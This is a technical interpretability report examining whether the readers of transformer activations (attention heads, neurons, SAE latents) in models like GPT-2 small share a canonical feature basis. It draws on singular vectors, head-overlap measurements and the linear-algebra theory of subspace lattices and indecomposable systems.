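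A transformer activation has many more readers than that. In GPT-2 small, one head's query has only 64 numbers and loses most of the activation, but the queries of a layer's 12 heads have 12 × 64 = 768 numbers in total, as many as the activation. If the 12 query matrices stacked together are invertible, as random matrices of that shape would be, the queries of one layer determine the vector that the heads read, and the only information lost is what the rescaling before the read removed. Keys, values, neurons and later layers can only add distinctions.

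There is also evidence about whole networks. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, different prompts almost surely lead to different final activations at the last token. The distance between two prompts' activations is a real-analytic function of the weights, a kind of smooth function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. At least one choice of weights separates the two prompts, so the distance isn't zero everywhere, and randomly drawn weights separate them with probability one. The paper also shows that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the exceptional set. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no collisions, and the paper's algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the exact input text from the activations at all positions of a layer.

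*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the proof extends from activations to the model's output probabilities. If that is right, a single reader is enough for triviality at the last layer, because the output layer separates every activation that any prompt produces there.

This evidence is only about exact equality. The theorem assumes smooth components and exact arithmetic, so it does not apply directly to ReLU networks or to quantised weights. The collision tests counted two activations as identical only if they were within 10⁻⁶ of each other, and the observed distances were far larger. The prompts are therefore distinguishable in principle, but the tests don't show that any reader responds to the differences in a way that affects what the network does next.

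A partition into single activations is awkward for the proposal because it meets, at least to the letter, the three conditions that Leask and colleagues set for canonical units. It is unique by construction, it leaves out no distinction, and a single activation cannot be split further. Yet it is useless as an account of the network, since it only lists every activation that has occurred at that layer.

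A useful version of the refinement therefore needs more than the readers' partitions. Coordinates help, as in the three-bit example, where the eight cells were already single activations and the informative part was that three bits generate them and each reader uses two. Sparsity can favour some coordinates over others. With a tolerance, x and y count as the same for a reader if its outputs on them are close. But each addition requires a choice that the set version avoided: which functions count as coordinates, how sparse is sparse enough, or how close is close enough. Closeness also doesn't sort activations into classes, because a reader's outputs on x and y can be close, and those on y and z can be close, while those on x and z are not.

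## How one reader's own basis is found, and how much readers overlap

A refinement built from coordinates needs a list of directions from each reader. A linear reader's weights determine which part of the activation matters, but not particular directions within that part. The methods for attention heads get those directions from either a geometric assumption or a researcher's choice of what to compare.

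### Row spaces and neurons

The output of a linear reader r(x) = Mx depends only on the component of x in the row space of M, which is the set of all weighted sums of M's rows. The component in the null space has no effect. The row space can be calculated from the weights alone, and for a query matrix in GPT-2 small it has at most 64 dimensions.

The row space doesn't come with a basis. Multiplying M on the left by an invertible matrix A changes the rows but not their span, and AM separates exactly the same activations as M. The same is true of attention heads. If W_Q becomes AW_Q and W_K becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K, the queries and keys change but their dot products stay the same, so the 64 numbers in a query have no individual meaning.

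The row space also doesn't reflect how much M stretches or shrinks each direction, so a direction that M shrinks to a thousandth of its length counts as much as one that M doubles. Keeping only the strong directions would require a cut-off, which would be another free parameter, like the dictionary size of an SAE.

An MLP neuron's basis is easy to find because the neuron reads the activation only through w·x, so the basis is the single direction w. Mixing the neurons of a layer, as A mixes the entries of a query, would change what the layer computes, because the nonlinear function σ acts on each neuron's sum separately. As de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) note in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, this makes the neuron basis of an MLP special by construction. The 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small give 3,072 directions in a 768-dimensional space,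 without any fitting. In the gated MLPs of Llama and many other recent models, each neuron multiplies two such readings and so has two input directions.

However, the direction w may not correspond to any one feature. Suppose the activation is f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular unit directions, and a neuron has w = d₁ + d₂. Its output depends only on f₁ + f₂, so you can't tell from w that the network represents the two values separately. If another neuron reads d₁ alone, the two neurons' sums together determine both features, but the directions they supply are d₁ + d₂ and d₁, not d₁ and d₂. With superposition, w·x also includes a contribution from every other active feature whose direction isn't perpendicular to w.

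### Singular vectors of the query-key matrix

A head's queries affect its attention only through their dot products with keys, so the natural object to decompose is the product of the two weight matrices. Up to a constant factor, the attention score before normalisation is

$$\ell(x,y)=x^{\top}\Omega\,y=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot x)(v_k\cdot y),\qquad \Omega=W_Q^{\top}W_K$$

where x is the activation at the position that sends the query and y is the activation at a position it may attend to. The sum is the singular value decomposition of Ω. The vectors u_k are perpendicular to one another and have unit length, the same goes for the v_k, and σ_k sets the strength of each pair. The method takes in two weight matrices and gives up to 64 pairs of directions for a head in GPT-2 small. Transforming queries and keys by A leaves Ω unchanged, so that ambiguity is gone. If the nonzero σ_k all differ,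 the vectors that go with them are unique up to sign. The cost is an assumption that the directions a head uses are perpendicular.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when an attention head's singular vectors match features in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They added one attention head to the toy model of superposition and trained it to attend when specified pairs of features were present, one at each position. With 20 features in 10 dimensions and a single relevant pair, training produced one large singular value, whose left vector matched the query-side feature and whose right vector matched the key-side feature. The two relevant features also became perpendicular to all the others, whereas without the head each feature shared an axis with another pointing the opposite way. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 relevant pairs,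 all 40 relevant features lined up with singular vectors.

They also proved what a head learns when a single feature pair, x₁ and y₁, determines its target scores. The trained Ω has only one nonzero singular value, and its vectors are

$$u_1\propto\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1,\qquad v_1\propto\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1,\qquad \Sigma_X=XX^{\top},\quad \Sigma_Y=YY^{\top}$$

where the columns of X and Y are the features that can occur at the query and key positions. The vector u₁ leans away from directions that many other features share. It matches x₁ exactly when the features spread evenly over all directions, because Σ_X is then a multiple of the identity.

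Features in real models probably aren't spread evenly. To test how much this matters, the team used SAE decoder directions as stand-ins for GPT-2's features. They then froze comparably uneven features in the toy model and trained only the head. The mean cosine similarity between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75, even near the most uneven setting. Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ_X improved the match, but computing Σ_X requires already knowing the features.

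The refinement may not need this correction. The network writes the feature along x₁, but the head responds to the component of the activation along u₁. A reader-specific basis should contain the direction the reader uses, which is u₁.

The perpendicularity assumption is a more serious problem. Suppose Ω = x₁y₁ᵀ + x₂y₂ᵀ, where all four are unit vectors, y₁ and y₂ are perpendicular, and x₁ and x₂ are 60° apart. The left singular vectors are then the sum and difference of x₁ and x₂, rescaled to unit length. Ignoring sign, the first is 30° from both features and the second is 60° from both, so neither is a feature. Equal strengths are a problem even when all the features are perpendicular, because when two singular values are equal, their singular vectors can be any perpendicular pair in the plane they span. The 20-pair experiment avoided such ties by giving each pair a different target score.

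Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If singular vectors match features and a pair of tokens contains few features that matter to the head, a few terms of the sum over k should account for most of the score. They examined heads that earlier work had linked to indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. They subtracted the average score of the other tokens from each attended token's score. In Pythia 160M, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to reach this difference, and the number fell during training. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the σ_k removed the sparsity. Most of the relevant heads in GPT-2 also needed few singular vectors, over 128 prompts.

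These counts can overstate sparsity, because a few large positive terms can reach the total while many other positive and negative terms cancel out. Some heads were also much less sparse. Still, the rotation test makes it unlikely that a few dominant singular values explain the result. The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values, so discarding a head's weak directions could remove the ones that matter most for a given input.

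A head can also have more relevant features than dimensions, in which case the decomposition can't give each feature its own direction. When this happened in the toy model, most singular vectors still matched features, but some features overlapped within the head, and the least important ones shared a pair of singular vectors.

### Contrastive covariances

Another approach starts with a variable that a researcher suspects the head uses, such as the category of a word. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect many queries q. For each one they take a key k⁺ that matches it on the variable and a key k⁻ that does not, ideally with everything else equal. They then compute

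$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{+})^{\top}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{-})^{\top}\big]$$

Contributions from other variables cancel in the difference. A singular value decomposition of ΔC gives one subspace for the variable in the head's query space and another in its key space. The number of singular values needed to cover 99% of the squared size of ΔC estimates how many dimensions the variable occupies. A direction u in query space corresponds to the direction W_Qᵀu in the activation, because u·(W_Q x) = (W_Qᵀu)·x. These activation directions can therefore serve as input to the refinement.

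Lee and colleagues first tried the method on single heads trained to find one item among 16 by matching two hidden variables. It recovered the dimensions of both variables when their total was below the head's dimension, which was 8 or 16. To check the subspaces, they swapped two keys' components within them. Swapping both variables moved all the attention from the correct item to the other one, while swaps in random subspaces of the same size moved much less. When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in superposition and the method no longer separated them.

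The head's units can also be smaller than the ones the researcher chose. Each hidden variable had several independent coordinates, and a head with enough capacity matched each one separately. The method returned the whole variable as a single subspace because the comparison was defined over whole variables.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the team studied heads that attend to list items of a requested category. Each of five categories took up one dimension. Swapping key components in the five-dimensional subspace moved much more attention from one category to another than swapping them in a random subspace, but not all of it. For heads that link an object to the box that holds it, the team separated the object's place in the list (usually two or three dimensions) from its identity (usually nine or ten). Swapping both shifted most of the attention, and some of the score remained unexplained. If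 two such subspaces overlap, each one's share of the score depends on which one the researcher removes first.

Contrastive covariances give strong evidence about part of a head's basis. But a refinement built from them alone would contain only variables that someone thought to test, and the unexplained part of the scores suggests that the heads also use others.

### Key subspaces overlap, value subspaces mostly do not

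Row spaces are a poor basis for a single reader, but they are useful for comparing readers, because computing them requires no choice of features. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the heads of a layer with a quantity called the overlap dimension. For H heads with key matrices W_{K,1}, …, W_{K,H}, it is

$$\mathrm{OD}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\operatorname{rank}(W_{K,h})-\operatorname{rank}\big[W_{K,1},\dots,W_{K,H}\big]$$

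where the last term is the rank of all the matrices joined together. In GPT-2 small, with 12 heads of 64 dimensions, it would be 0 if the heads' subspaces were linearly independent and 704 if they were all the same.

The study tracked this number through the training of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public intermediate checkpoints. Early in training, the heads of a layer shared fewer than five dimensions for keys, queries or values. The overlap then rose steeply for keys, more slowly for queries, and hardly at all for values. Heads in a layer therefore come to use many of the same directions for their keys while still copying different information.

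The paper describes the value subspaces as nearly orthogonal, but the overlap dimension cannot establish this, because two subspaces can be linearly independent and still meet at a very small angle. Trained matrices also rarely lack full rank in exact arithmetic, so any computed rank depends on a numerical tolerance.

The value result is relevant to whether the refinement is trivial. If the heads' dimensions add up to the width of the activation, as in GPT-2 small, each shared dimension leaves one dimension that no head in the layer reads. Overlapping keys therefore lose part of the activation, while almost independent values lose almost none of it. The values of one such layer would then nearly determine the activation even if its keys did not.

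The same study measured how well one head's vectors predict another's. On about 30,000 tokens of web text in Llama 3.1 8B, it fitted a linear regression for every pair of heads, then used the five best heads together. Five heads explained 76% of the variance of another head's keys on average. With a single head, the median was 57% by one of the paper's counts and about 50% by another. Before training, the average was below 5%. In OLMo-2, the best predictors were mostly in other layers at the start of training, but within 100,000 steps most were in the same layer.

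One head can predict another without sharing a subspace with it. If French text and accented letters nearly always occur together, a head that reads one will predict a head that reads the other, even if the two directions are far apart. Values also became more predictable as the study added reference heads, although the heads' subspaces were nearly independent. The 76% therefore depends partly on the text as well as on the readers.

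The unexplained variance also affects the model's performance. The study halved the memory used for keys and values by storing them for only some heads and rebuilding the rest. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 4.5 percentage points for Falcon3 10B, 5.5 for Qwen3 32B and 9.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Rebuilding keys did much less damage than rebuilding values.

Franco and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some singular vectors are nearly identical across several heads. Together with the overlap measurements, this suggests that heads share only some of their basis directions. Pooling all the heads' directions would count the shared ones many times, and using one head's basis for the whole layer would leave out directions that only other heads read.

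### Which SAE latents the next layer's heads use

Row spaces don't show whether readers share interpretable features. To address this, Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, pass the decoder direction of every SAE latent through the query and key matrices of the next layer's heads, then compute how much attention each latent, acting as a query, would give to each latent acting as a key. A query specialist gives more than 95% of its attention to its top ten keys in at least one head. A key hub receives on average more than 25% of the attention of its top ten queries in at least one head.

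| Model | Query specialists (over 95%) | Same, over 50% | Key hubs (over 25%) | Same, over 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.5% | 59.3% | 2.9% | 14.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 72.8% | 6.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 21.1% | 0.9% | 3.6% |

These are averages over all layers. The totals are large because a latent qualifies if even one head meets the condition, though each head has few specialists. A typical specialist matters in this way to only a few heads, as one would expect if heads had partly separate bases.

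Liu and Deng tested the classification by removing latents from the model's activation on text where they were active. In 35 tests on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they compared each specialist or hub with another latent of similar size that was active at the same position. For the median pair in each test, removing a query specialist changed its head's attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing its partner. For key hubs, the ratio was between 9 and 37. The weights therefore identify latents that affect the next layer's attention.

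The percentages themselves are less reliable. The calculation normalises each decoder direction on its own, as if one latent made up the entire activation, which probably makes the latent's attention look more concentrated than it is in practice. The authors found that normalisation hardly changes the ranking of latents, but a fixed threshold depends on absolute size as well as rank. The calculation also makes each latent compete for attention with every other latent in the dictionary, whereas only a small number are active in real text.

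The share of specialists depends on the SAE's dictionary size as well as on the heads. The Llama SAEs have 32,768 latents and those for Gemma 2 9B have 16,384, and Liu and Deng suggest that this difference accounts for part of the gap between the two models. If a larger SAE splits one direction between two latents, each has only part of the original score and may miss the threshold.

The method also extends to the output layer, which is another reader. In the Gemma models, 24.0% of latents in the 2B model and 25.6% in the 9B promote a coherent group of tokens when passed through the output matrix. In most layers, these latents take part in the next layer's attention less than other latents, although the two distributions overlap substantially. In the early layers of Llama, latents that respond to particular input tokens can take part more than the others. The output layer and the attention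 heads therefore favour partly different latents, and the difference depends on depth and model.

### The native axes and other shared bases

If the readers overlap, perhaps they share a basis that the network already provides. The obvious candidate is the activation's native coordinate axes, which Anthropic found to be somewhat special in trained models. De Varda and colleagues tested how special these axes are in 12 language models from six families. For each coordinate of one model, they used one set of sentences to find the most strongly correlated coordinate of another model, then measured the correlation on other sentences. They repeated the test after randomly rotating the other model's activations, which mixes the axes but preserves all distances between activations.

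The native axes did slightly better than randomly rotated ones. With Pythia 160M as the reference model, the average correlation was 0.27 on native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and it fell in all 12 comparisons. When de Varda and colleagues matched axes to linguistic properties such as grammatical acceptability or a word's emotional tone, the native axes' advantage was between 0.018 and 0.054. A rotation they optimised for the match did better than the native axes in every model, by a wide margin except in comparisons with brain recordings. They call the native axes "partially canonical".

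They also tested whether a linear readout can use fewer coordinates on the native axes than after random rotations. They fitted ridge regressions, which are linear regressions that penalize large weights, to predict the linguistic properties from the activations. They then computed the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. The kurtosis was higher on the native axes in every model.

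This result is weaker evidence about readers than it first appears, because the team fitted the regressions and the network's own heads and neurons played no part in them. It shows that the native axes would allow a sparse readout of these properties, but not that the network reads sparsely. Computing the same statistic on the rows of the query, key and value matrices and on neurons' input weights would test that directly. The advantage of the native axes may also come from how the network writes to them, not how it reads from them. One explanation the paper considers is that a coordinate that receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons takes on their tuning.

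A shared basis could also consist of subspaces instead of single axes. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, find subspaces without using any reader. They learn a rotation of the activation space and divide the rotated axes into blocks. They choose the rotation so that, within each block, every activation lies close to its nearest neighbour, and they merge blocks that share too much information.

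They tested the blocks on five variables from known circuits in GPT-2 small by changing one variable in the input and measuring which blocks carried the effect. On a scale where 0 means an even spread and 1 means that one block carries everything, the average concentration was 0.71, against 0.21 for random blocks. For future work, they suggest using the weights to determine which blocks each head reads. If most heads read some blocks whole and ignored the rest, the blocks would be a good but coarse shared basis for attention.

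Readers can also use the same units in different ways. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, tested an image classifier, ViT-B/16, on pictures with altered backgrounds. Damping how one fixed group of 384 units responded to the alteration increased the alteration's effect on the gap between one pair of class scores and reduced its effect on another gap. Damping a second group did the opposite. The changes were tiny, at most 0.0004 in the score gap, and were measured on one model and 264 images.

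A reversed sign alone would not affect the refinement, since a linear reader with weights −w separates the same activations as one with weights w, but a different mixture of units would. Suppose a and b are the responses of two groups of units, and one reader depends on a + b and another on a − b. The two readers use the same units but different directions, and a basis made of those two directions suits both. If a third reader depended on a + 2b, no basis of the plane would give each reader a single direction.

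## Linear readers: when one basis can serve them all

Readers of a + b, a − b and a + 2b cannot share a basis of the plane, although any two of them can. An exact algebraic criterion determines which collections of subspaces can share a basis. Its application to a network's readers is new in this report.

### From readers to subspaces

The output of a linear reader r(x) = Mx depends on x only through the row space of M, so one can treat the reader as that subspace, U. A basis b₁, …, b_d of the activation space gives each activation x the d coordinates cᵢ = bᵢ·x. If b₁, b₂ and b₃ span U, every row of M is a combination of these three vectors, so the output depends only on c₁, c₂ and c₃. Each of the three vectors is also a combination of M's rows, so the output determines all three coordinates. Conversely, if a reader's output and a group of coordinates determine each other, the matching basis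 vectors span U.

A basis is adapted to several subspaces if each subspace is spanned by a subset of the basis vectors. For readers, this means that each reader depends only on certain coordinates and its output determines those coordinates. Without the second condition any basis would qualify, because the set of coordinates a reader depends on could include all of them.

The vectors bᵢ are directions for reading the activation x, and a second set of vectors, w₁, …, w_d, rebuilds it as x = c₁w₁ + … + c_dw_d. Adding a multiple of wᵢ to x changes cᵢ and no other coordinate, so a reader that doesn't use cᵢ has wᵢ in its null space. Whenever the b's are an adapted basis for the readers' row spaces, the w's are therefore an adapted basis for their null spaces. The criterion gives the same answer whether it is applied to the row spaces or the null spaces.

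### The distributive law

Take the readers' subspaces and add all their sums and intersections, then the sums and intersections of those, and so on. The result is the lattice that the subspaces generate. It is distributive if all its members satisfy

$$X\cap(Y+Z)=(X\cap Y)+(X\cap Z)$$

A finite collection of subspaces has an adapted basis if and only if the lattice they generate is distributive. *Bubble Sort and Howe Duality for Staircase Matrices* (Khoroshkin and Makedonskyi, 2025) states this criterion as a known fact of linear algebra and cites Polishchuk and Positselski for it.

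One direction has a short proof. In an adapted basis, each subspace is spanned by a set of basis vectors. The sum of two subspaces is spanned by the union of their sets, and their intersection is spanned by the intersection of their sets. Unions and intersections of sets obey the distributive law, so sums and intersections of these subspaces do too.

For the other direction, suppose the lattice is distributive. Then every member can be written as a sum of intersections of the original subspaces, so the lattice is finite. (Without distributivity it can be infinite, as it is when generated by four lines in general position in three-dimensional space.) Add the zero subspace and the whole space to the lattice, which keeps it distributive, and list the members so that each comes after all those inside it. For each member V, let V′ be the sum of the members strictly inside V, and pick vectors that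 extend a basis of V′ to a basis of V. The vectors picked for V and for the members inside it then span V.

It remains to show that all the picked vectors are independent. Suppose a combination of the vectors picked at V also lies in the sum of earlier members Y₁ + … + Y_k. By the distributive law, it lies in (V∩Y₁) + … + (V∩Y_k). Each of these intersections is a strictly smaller member than V, so the combination lies in V′. The only such combination is zero, because the vectors picked at V extend a basis of V′.

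The proof also shows that a basis stays adapted when we add any vector of V′ to a vector picked at V. Suppose reader A reads the plane of axes 1 and 2, and reader B reads the plane of axes 2 and 3. The vector e₂ is fixed up to scale, because the line through it is the intersection of the two planes. But e₁ + 5e₂ can replace e₁, and e₃ + 5e₂ can replace e₃. This is the linear counterpart of the choice between "bit 1" and "bits 1 and 2 differ" in the three-bit example. The readers determine how many coordinates each group of readers uses, but they fix a coordinate's direction only when its line is a member of the lattice.

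### Two subspaces always work, three may not

Two subspaces U and V always have an adapted basis. A basis of U∩V can be extended to a basis of U and, separately, to a basis of V. Together these vectors form a basis of U + V, and any extension of it to a basis of the whole space is adapted to both U and V.

The angle between the subspaces doesn't affect whether one basis can serve all the readers. For example, Enomoto and Watatani show in *Relative Position of Four Subspaces in a Hilbert Space* that an invertible linear map can make two lines at any angle between 0 and 90 degrees perpendicular. The angle does affect how usable the coordinates are. If two readers have unit read directions 1 degree apart, the matching w's each have length 1/sin 1°, or about 57, so an error of 0.01 in one coordinate moves the rebuilt activation by 0.57.

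Even three readers may have no basis that serves them all. Suppose they read e₁, e₂ and e₁ + e₂ in the plane. An adapted basis would need a vector on each of three different lines, but a basis of the plane has only two vectors. The distributive law X ∩ (Y + Z) = (X ∩ Y) + (X ∩ Z) also fails for these lines. If X is the line through e₁ and Y and Z are the other two, then Y + Z is the whole plane, so the left side is X. But X meets each of the other lines only at zero, so the right side is zero.

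A change of basis turns any triple of distinct lines in a plane into this one. For the readers of a + b, a − b and a + 2b, if e₁ = 1.5(a + b) and e₂ = −0.5(a − b), then a + 2b = e₁ + e₂. Any two of the three readers can supply the basis, and the third then depends on both coordinates. Someone who starts with a "French" reader and a "question" reader will describe the third as reading a mixture, but someone who starts with the "French" reader and the third will describe the "question" reader that way.

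### Readers that bring whole bases

Some methods, such as the singular value decomposition of a head's query-key matrix, assign a reader specific directions as well as a subspace. Each direction then adds a separate constraint on how to divide the activation, and a common refinement has to satisfy them all.

Suppose one reader brings the basis e₁, e₂ of the plane, and another brings the same basis rotated by 45 degrees. For a line at angle φ to e₁, Samoilenko and Yakymenko (2008), in *n-Subspaces in Linear and Unitary Spaces*, give the matrix of the orthogonal projection. At 45 degrees all its entries are ½. If P is the projection onto e₁ and Q the projection onto the rotated line, then

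$$PQ=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad QP=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two products differ, so P and Q do not commute, which rules out a common refinement. Ellerman defines the refinement using the intersections of the two readers' lines. Here all four intersections are zero, so they can't span the plane.

The same test works for any two direct-sum decompositions. Each subspace in a decomposition has a projection, which keeps the part of a vector in that subspace and removes the parts in the others. If every projection from one decomposition commutes with every projection from the other, their products project onto the intersections and add up to the identity, so the intersections span the space. Conversely, if the decompositions have a common refinement, there is a basis in which all the projections are diagonal, so they commute.

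Two subspaces can have an adapted basis even when their orthogonal projections don't commute. For example, the lines through e₁ and e₁ + e₂ have those two vectors as an adapted basis. The failure comes from the four lines that two whole bases contain. Bhattacharjee (2026) shows in *Parameter-Robust Subspace Correction with Multiple Semidefinite Penalties* that commuting orthogonal projections guarantee distributivity for any number of subspaces, but the two lines above show that commuting isn't necessary.

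Two attention heads could therefore read the same subspace and still have no common refinement, if their singular vectors are at 45 degrees. Whether their bases really conflict depends on whether singular vectors are the right basis for a head.

### Pieces that cannot be split

When no adapted basis exists, one can still split the space as far as the readers permit. Enomoto and Watatani call a system of subspaces decomposable if the whole space is a direct sum of two non-zero parts, H₁ and H₂, and each subspace is the sum of its intersections with H₁ and H₂. Otherwise the system is indecomposable. Equivalently, a system is indecomposable if zero and the identity are the only linear maps that send each subspace into itself and equal their own square.

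An indecomposable piece of dimension one is a coordinate that each reader either uses or ignores. In a larger piece, the readers use the dimensions in incompatible ways, so no choice of coordinates within it suits all of them. An adapted basis exists exactly when every piece has dimension one.

Two subspaces have four kinds of indecomposable piece, all one-dimensional. A piece can be read by neither reader, only the first, only the second, or both. Three subspaces have nine kinds. Eight are one-dimensional, one for each subset of the readers, and the ninth is a plane containing three distinct lines, one for each reader.

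Enomoto and Watatani prove that there are no others in finite dimensions, a result they credit to Gelfand and Ponomarev. In an indecomposable triple of dimension two or more, any two of the subspaces meet only at zero and together span the whole space. The space is therefore the direct sum of the first two subspaces, which have equal dimension, and in suitable coordinates the third consists of all vectors (v, v). Splitting the first subspace into lines then splits the whole triple into planes, each containing one line from each subspace, so an indecomposable triple has only one such plane.

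This classification also measures how badly three readers fail to share a basis. The activation space splits into one-dimensional pieces and planes with three lines. The one-dimensional pieces satisfy the distributive law, and each plane adds one dimension to the gap between the law's two sides. The number of planes is therefore the dimension of X∩(Y+Z) minus the dimension of (X∩Y)+(X∩Z).

With four subspaces, the list of indecomposable pieces becomes infinite. For example, each number μ gives a system of four lines in the plane, through e₁, e₂, e₁ + e₂ and e₁ + μe₂. Samoilenko and Yakymenko list these systems as inequivalent for different values of μ other than 0 and 1, so no change of coordinates removes μ. The pieces also have no maximum size. From any n × n matrix T, Enomoto and Watatani build four subspaces of a 2n-dimensional space, consisting of the vectors (v, 0), (0, v), (v, Tv)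 and (v, v) respectively. Two matrices give equivalent systems exactly when a change of basis turns one into the other. A matrix with no two nonzero complementary invariant subspaces, such as a single Jordan block, gives an indecomposable system, and Jordan blocks come in every size.

Gelfand and Ponomarev nevertheless classified all the quadruples, and others have since found more proofs. *Functorial embeddings associated with the Four Subspace Problem* (Dorado and Medina, 2026) reviews this work and explains that the problem is "tame". In each dimension, a family with one continuous parameter covers all but finitely many of the indecomposable systems.

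Five subspaces are much harder to classify. Samoilenko and Yakymenko replace Tv in the construction above with Av and add a fifth subspace of vectors (v, Bv), where A and B are any two matrices. Classifying the results then includes classifying pairs of matrices up to a simultaneous change of basis. Nobody has a usable list of such pairs, so there is no general catalogue of the pieces into which five subspaces can split. One can still analyse a particular network, because the maps that preserve its readers' subspaces are the solutions of a system of linear equations, and one can search those solutions for a split.

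Larger pieces are atomic in the sense that no direct sum divides them, so one could count them as features. But it would be odd to call a plane a single feature if each of three readers uses a different direction in it.

### A dimension count for GPT-2 small

The following calculation for one layer of GPT-2 small assumes that the readers' subspaces are in general position, as they would be for random matrices. It is not a measurement of the trained weights.

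The layer's 12 query subspaces, with 64 dimensions each, exactly fill the 768-dimensional activation space. They are independent, so they have an adapted basis with one block of 64 coordinates per head. This basis isn't very informative, because no coordinate serves two heads and any basis within a block is as good as another.

The layer also reads the activation through 12 key matrices and 12 value matrices. Adding one key subspace to the 12 query subspaces breaks the distributive law, because the key subspace lies inside their sum, which is the whole space, but meets each of them only at zero. The space then splits into 64 pieces of 12 dimensions, each containing one line from each of the 13 subspaces. In suitable coordinates, these lines are the 12 axes and the line spanned by the sum of the 12 basis vectors.

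Any linear map that preserves the first 13 subspaces must apply the same 64 × 64 matrix in every query block. To preserve a fourteenth as well, that matrix must commute with 11 general 64 × 64 matrices, so it must be a multiple of the identity. The fourteenth subspace therefore joins all the pieces into a single indecomposable piece of 768 dimensions, with 22 of the layer's 36 attention subspaces still to add.

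Neurons produce the same result faster. If we treat each of a layer's 3,072 neurons as a reader of w·x, then 768 neurons in general position supply a basis. The next neuron's direction has a nonzero component along every vector in that basis, so adding that neuron makes the space indecomposable.

Measurements on OLMo-2 found that the key subspaces of a layer overlap heavily, so trained heads are not in general position. Overlap alone doesn't settle whether an adapted basis exists. Suppose three heads each read 64 dimensions and together span 128. They might share 32 dimensions and have 32 private dimensions each, in which case an adapted basis exists. Or they might be in general position inside the 128 dimensions, which then split into 64 planes with three lines each, and no adapted basis exists. The overlap, computed as the sum of the heads' dimensions minus their joint rank, is 192 − 128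 = 64 in both cases. Telling them apart requires measuring intersections as well as joint ranks.

### A dictionary with every read direction

Superposition suggests dropping the limit of 768 directions. An overcomplete dictionary can contain every direction that any reader uses, so the readers of e₁, e₂ and e₁ + e₂ each get their own entry. This is the pooled dictionary refinement defined earlier, in which each read direction must itself be an entry. For one layer of GPT-2 small, pooling 64 directions (such as singular vectors) from each of the 36 attention subspaces and one from each neuron gives 2,304 + 3,072 = 5,376 directions, seven times the dimension of the activation.

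The price, as with SAEs, is that the activation no longer determines its own coefficients. With the three-direction dictionary, for every number t,

$$(3,1)=(3-t)\,e_1+(1-t)\,e_2+t\,(e_1+e_2)$$

The values t = 0, t = 1 and t = 3 tie for the fewest non-zero coefficients, with two each. Minimizing the sum of absolute values gives t = 1. A sparsity rule is therefore part of the definition of the features, and whether it gives a unique answer depends on how sparse the data are and which readers there are.

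One could record what each reader gets instead of coefficients, which here would be 3, 1 and 4. The activation determines these numbers, but they are redundant because the third is always the sum of the other two, so an intervention can't change one of them alone. In the layer of GPT-2 small, the 5,376 readings would satisfy 4,608 linear relations.

Bhattacharjee shows a further consequence of the three lines in a paper about numerical solvers for equations with several penalty terms. The solver splits a vector among prescribed subspaces, which play the role of dictionary directions. In the example, these subspaces are the lines through e₁, e₂ and e₁ + e₂, and each penalty vanishes on one of them. A splitting that respects all the penalties must send the three vectors to (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). No linear rule does this, because a linear rule that sends e₁ and e₂ to the first two must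 send e₁ + e₂ to (1,1,0). By the same argument, an encoder that gives each direction in a feature dictionary its own entry must be nonlinear, as SAE encoders are.

The solver still works well. Its condition number, which measures how unevenly the preconditioned problem stretches different vectors, never exceeds 2, whatever the strengths of the penalties. Bhattacharjee calculates this bound directly for the example, while the proof for the general case uses a separate linear splitting for each ordering of the penalties by strength. A dictionary can therefore still be useful without a single linear decomposition, but a rule that changes with the reader one cares most about does not really give a canonical basis.

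Bhattacharjee's exact condition for the solver to stay reliable also makes sense for readers. For every group of readers, the dictionary directions that the whole group ignores must span everything the group ignores. A dictionary can satisfy this even when no basis is adapted, as the three lines do. But m penalties can require 2^m − 1 checks, and Bhattacharjee proves that in the worst case none follows from the others. For the 36 attention subspaces of one GPT-2 small layer, that would be about 69 billion checks.

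### Exact criteria and trained weights

All these criteria depend on exact coincidences, which trained weights rarely contain. Suppose two readers read e₁ and a third reads e₂, so that e₁ and e₂ form an adapted basis. If the direction of one of the first two readers is rotated by a tenth of a degree towards e₂, its output changes by less than 0.2% of the activation's length, but the readers now read three distinct lines in the plane, so there is no adapted basis.

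A basis can also satisfy the criterion while hiding a shared feature. Suppose two heads share one direction in the 768-dimensional space, and a slight change to the weights removes the exact intersection. An adapted basis still exists, as it does for any two subspaces, but it now has two nearly parallel read directions in place of the shared one, so the coordinates no longer show that the heads use the same feature.

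The GPT-2 count would therefore be much the same for a network whose heads had learned almost perfectly shared features, because a tiny amount of noise is enough to put their subspaces in general position. An exact test could find the space indecomposable whether or not training had produced nearly shared features.

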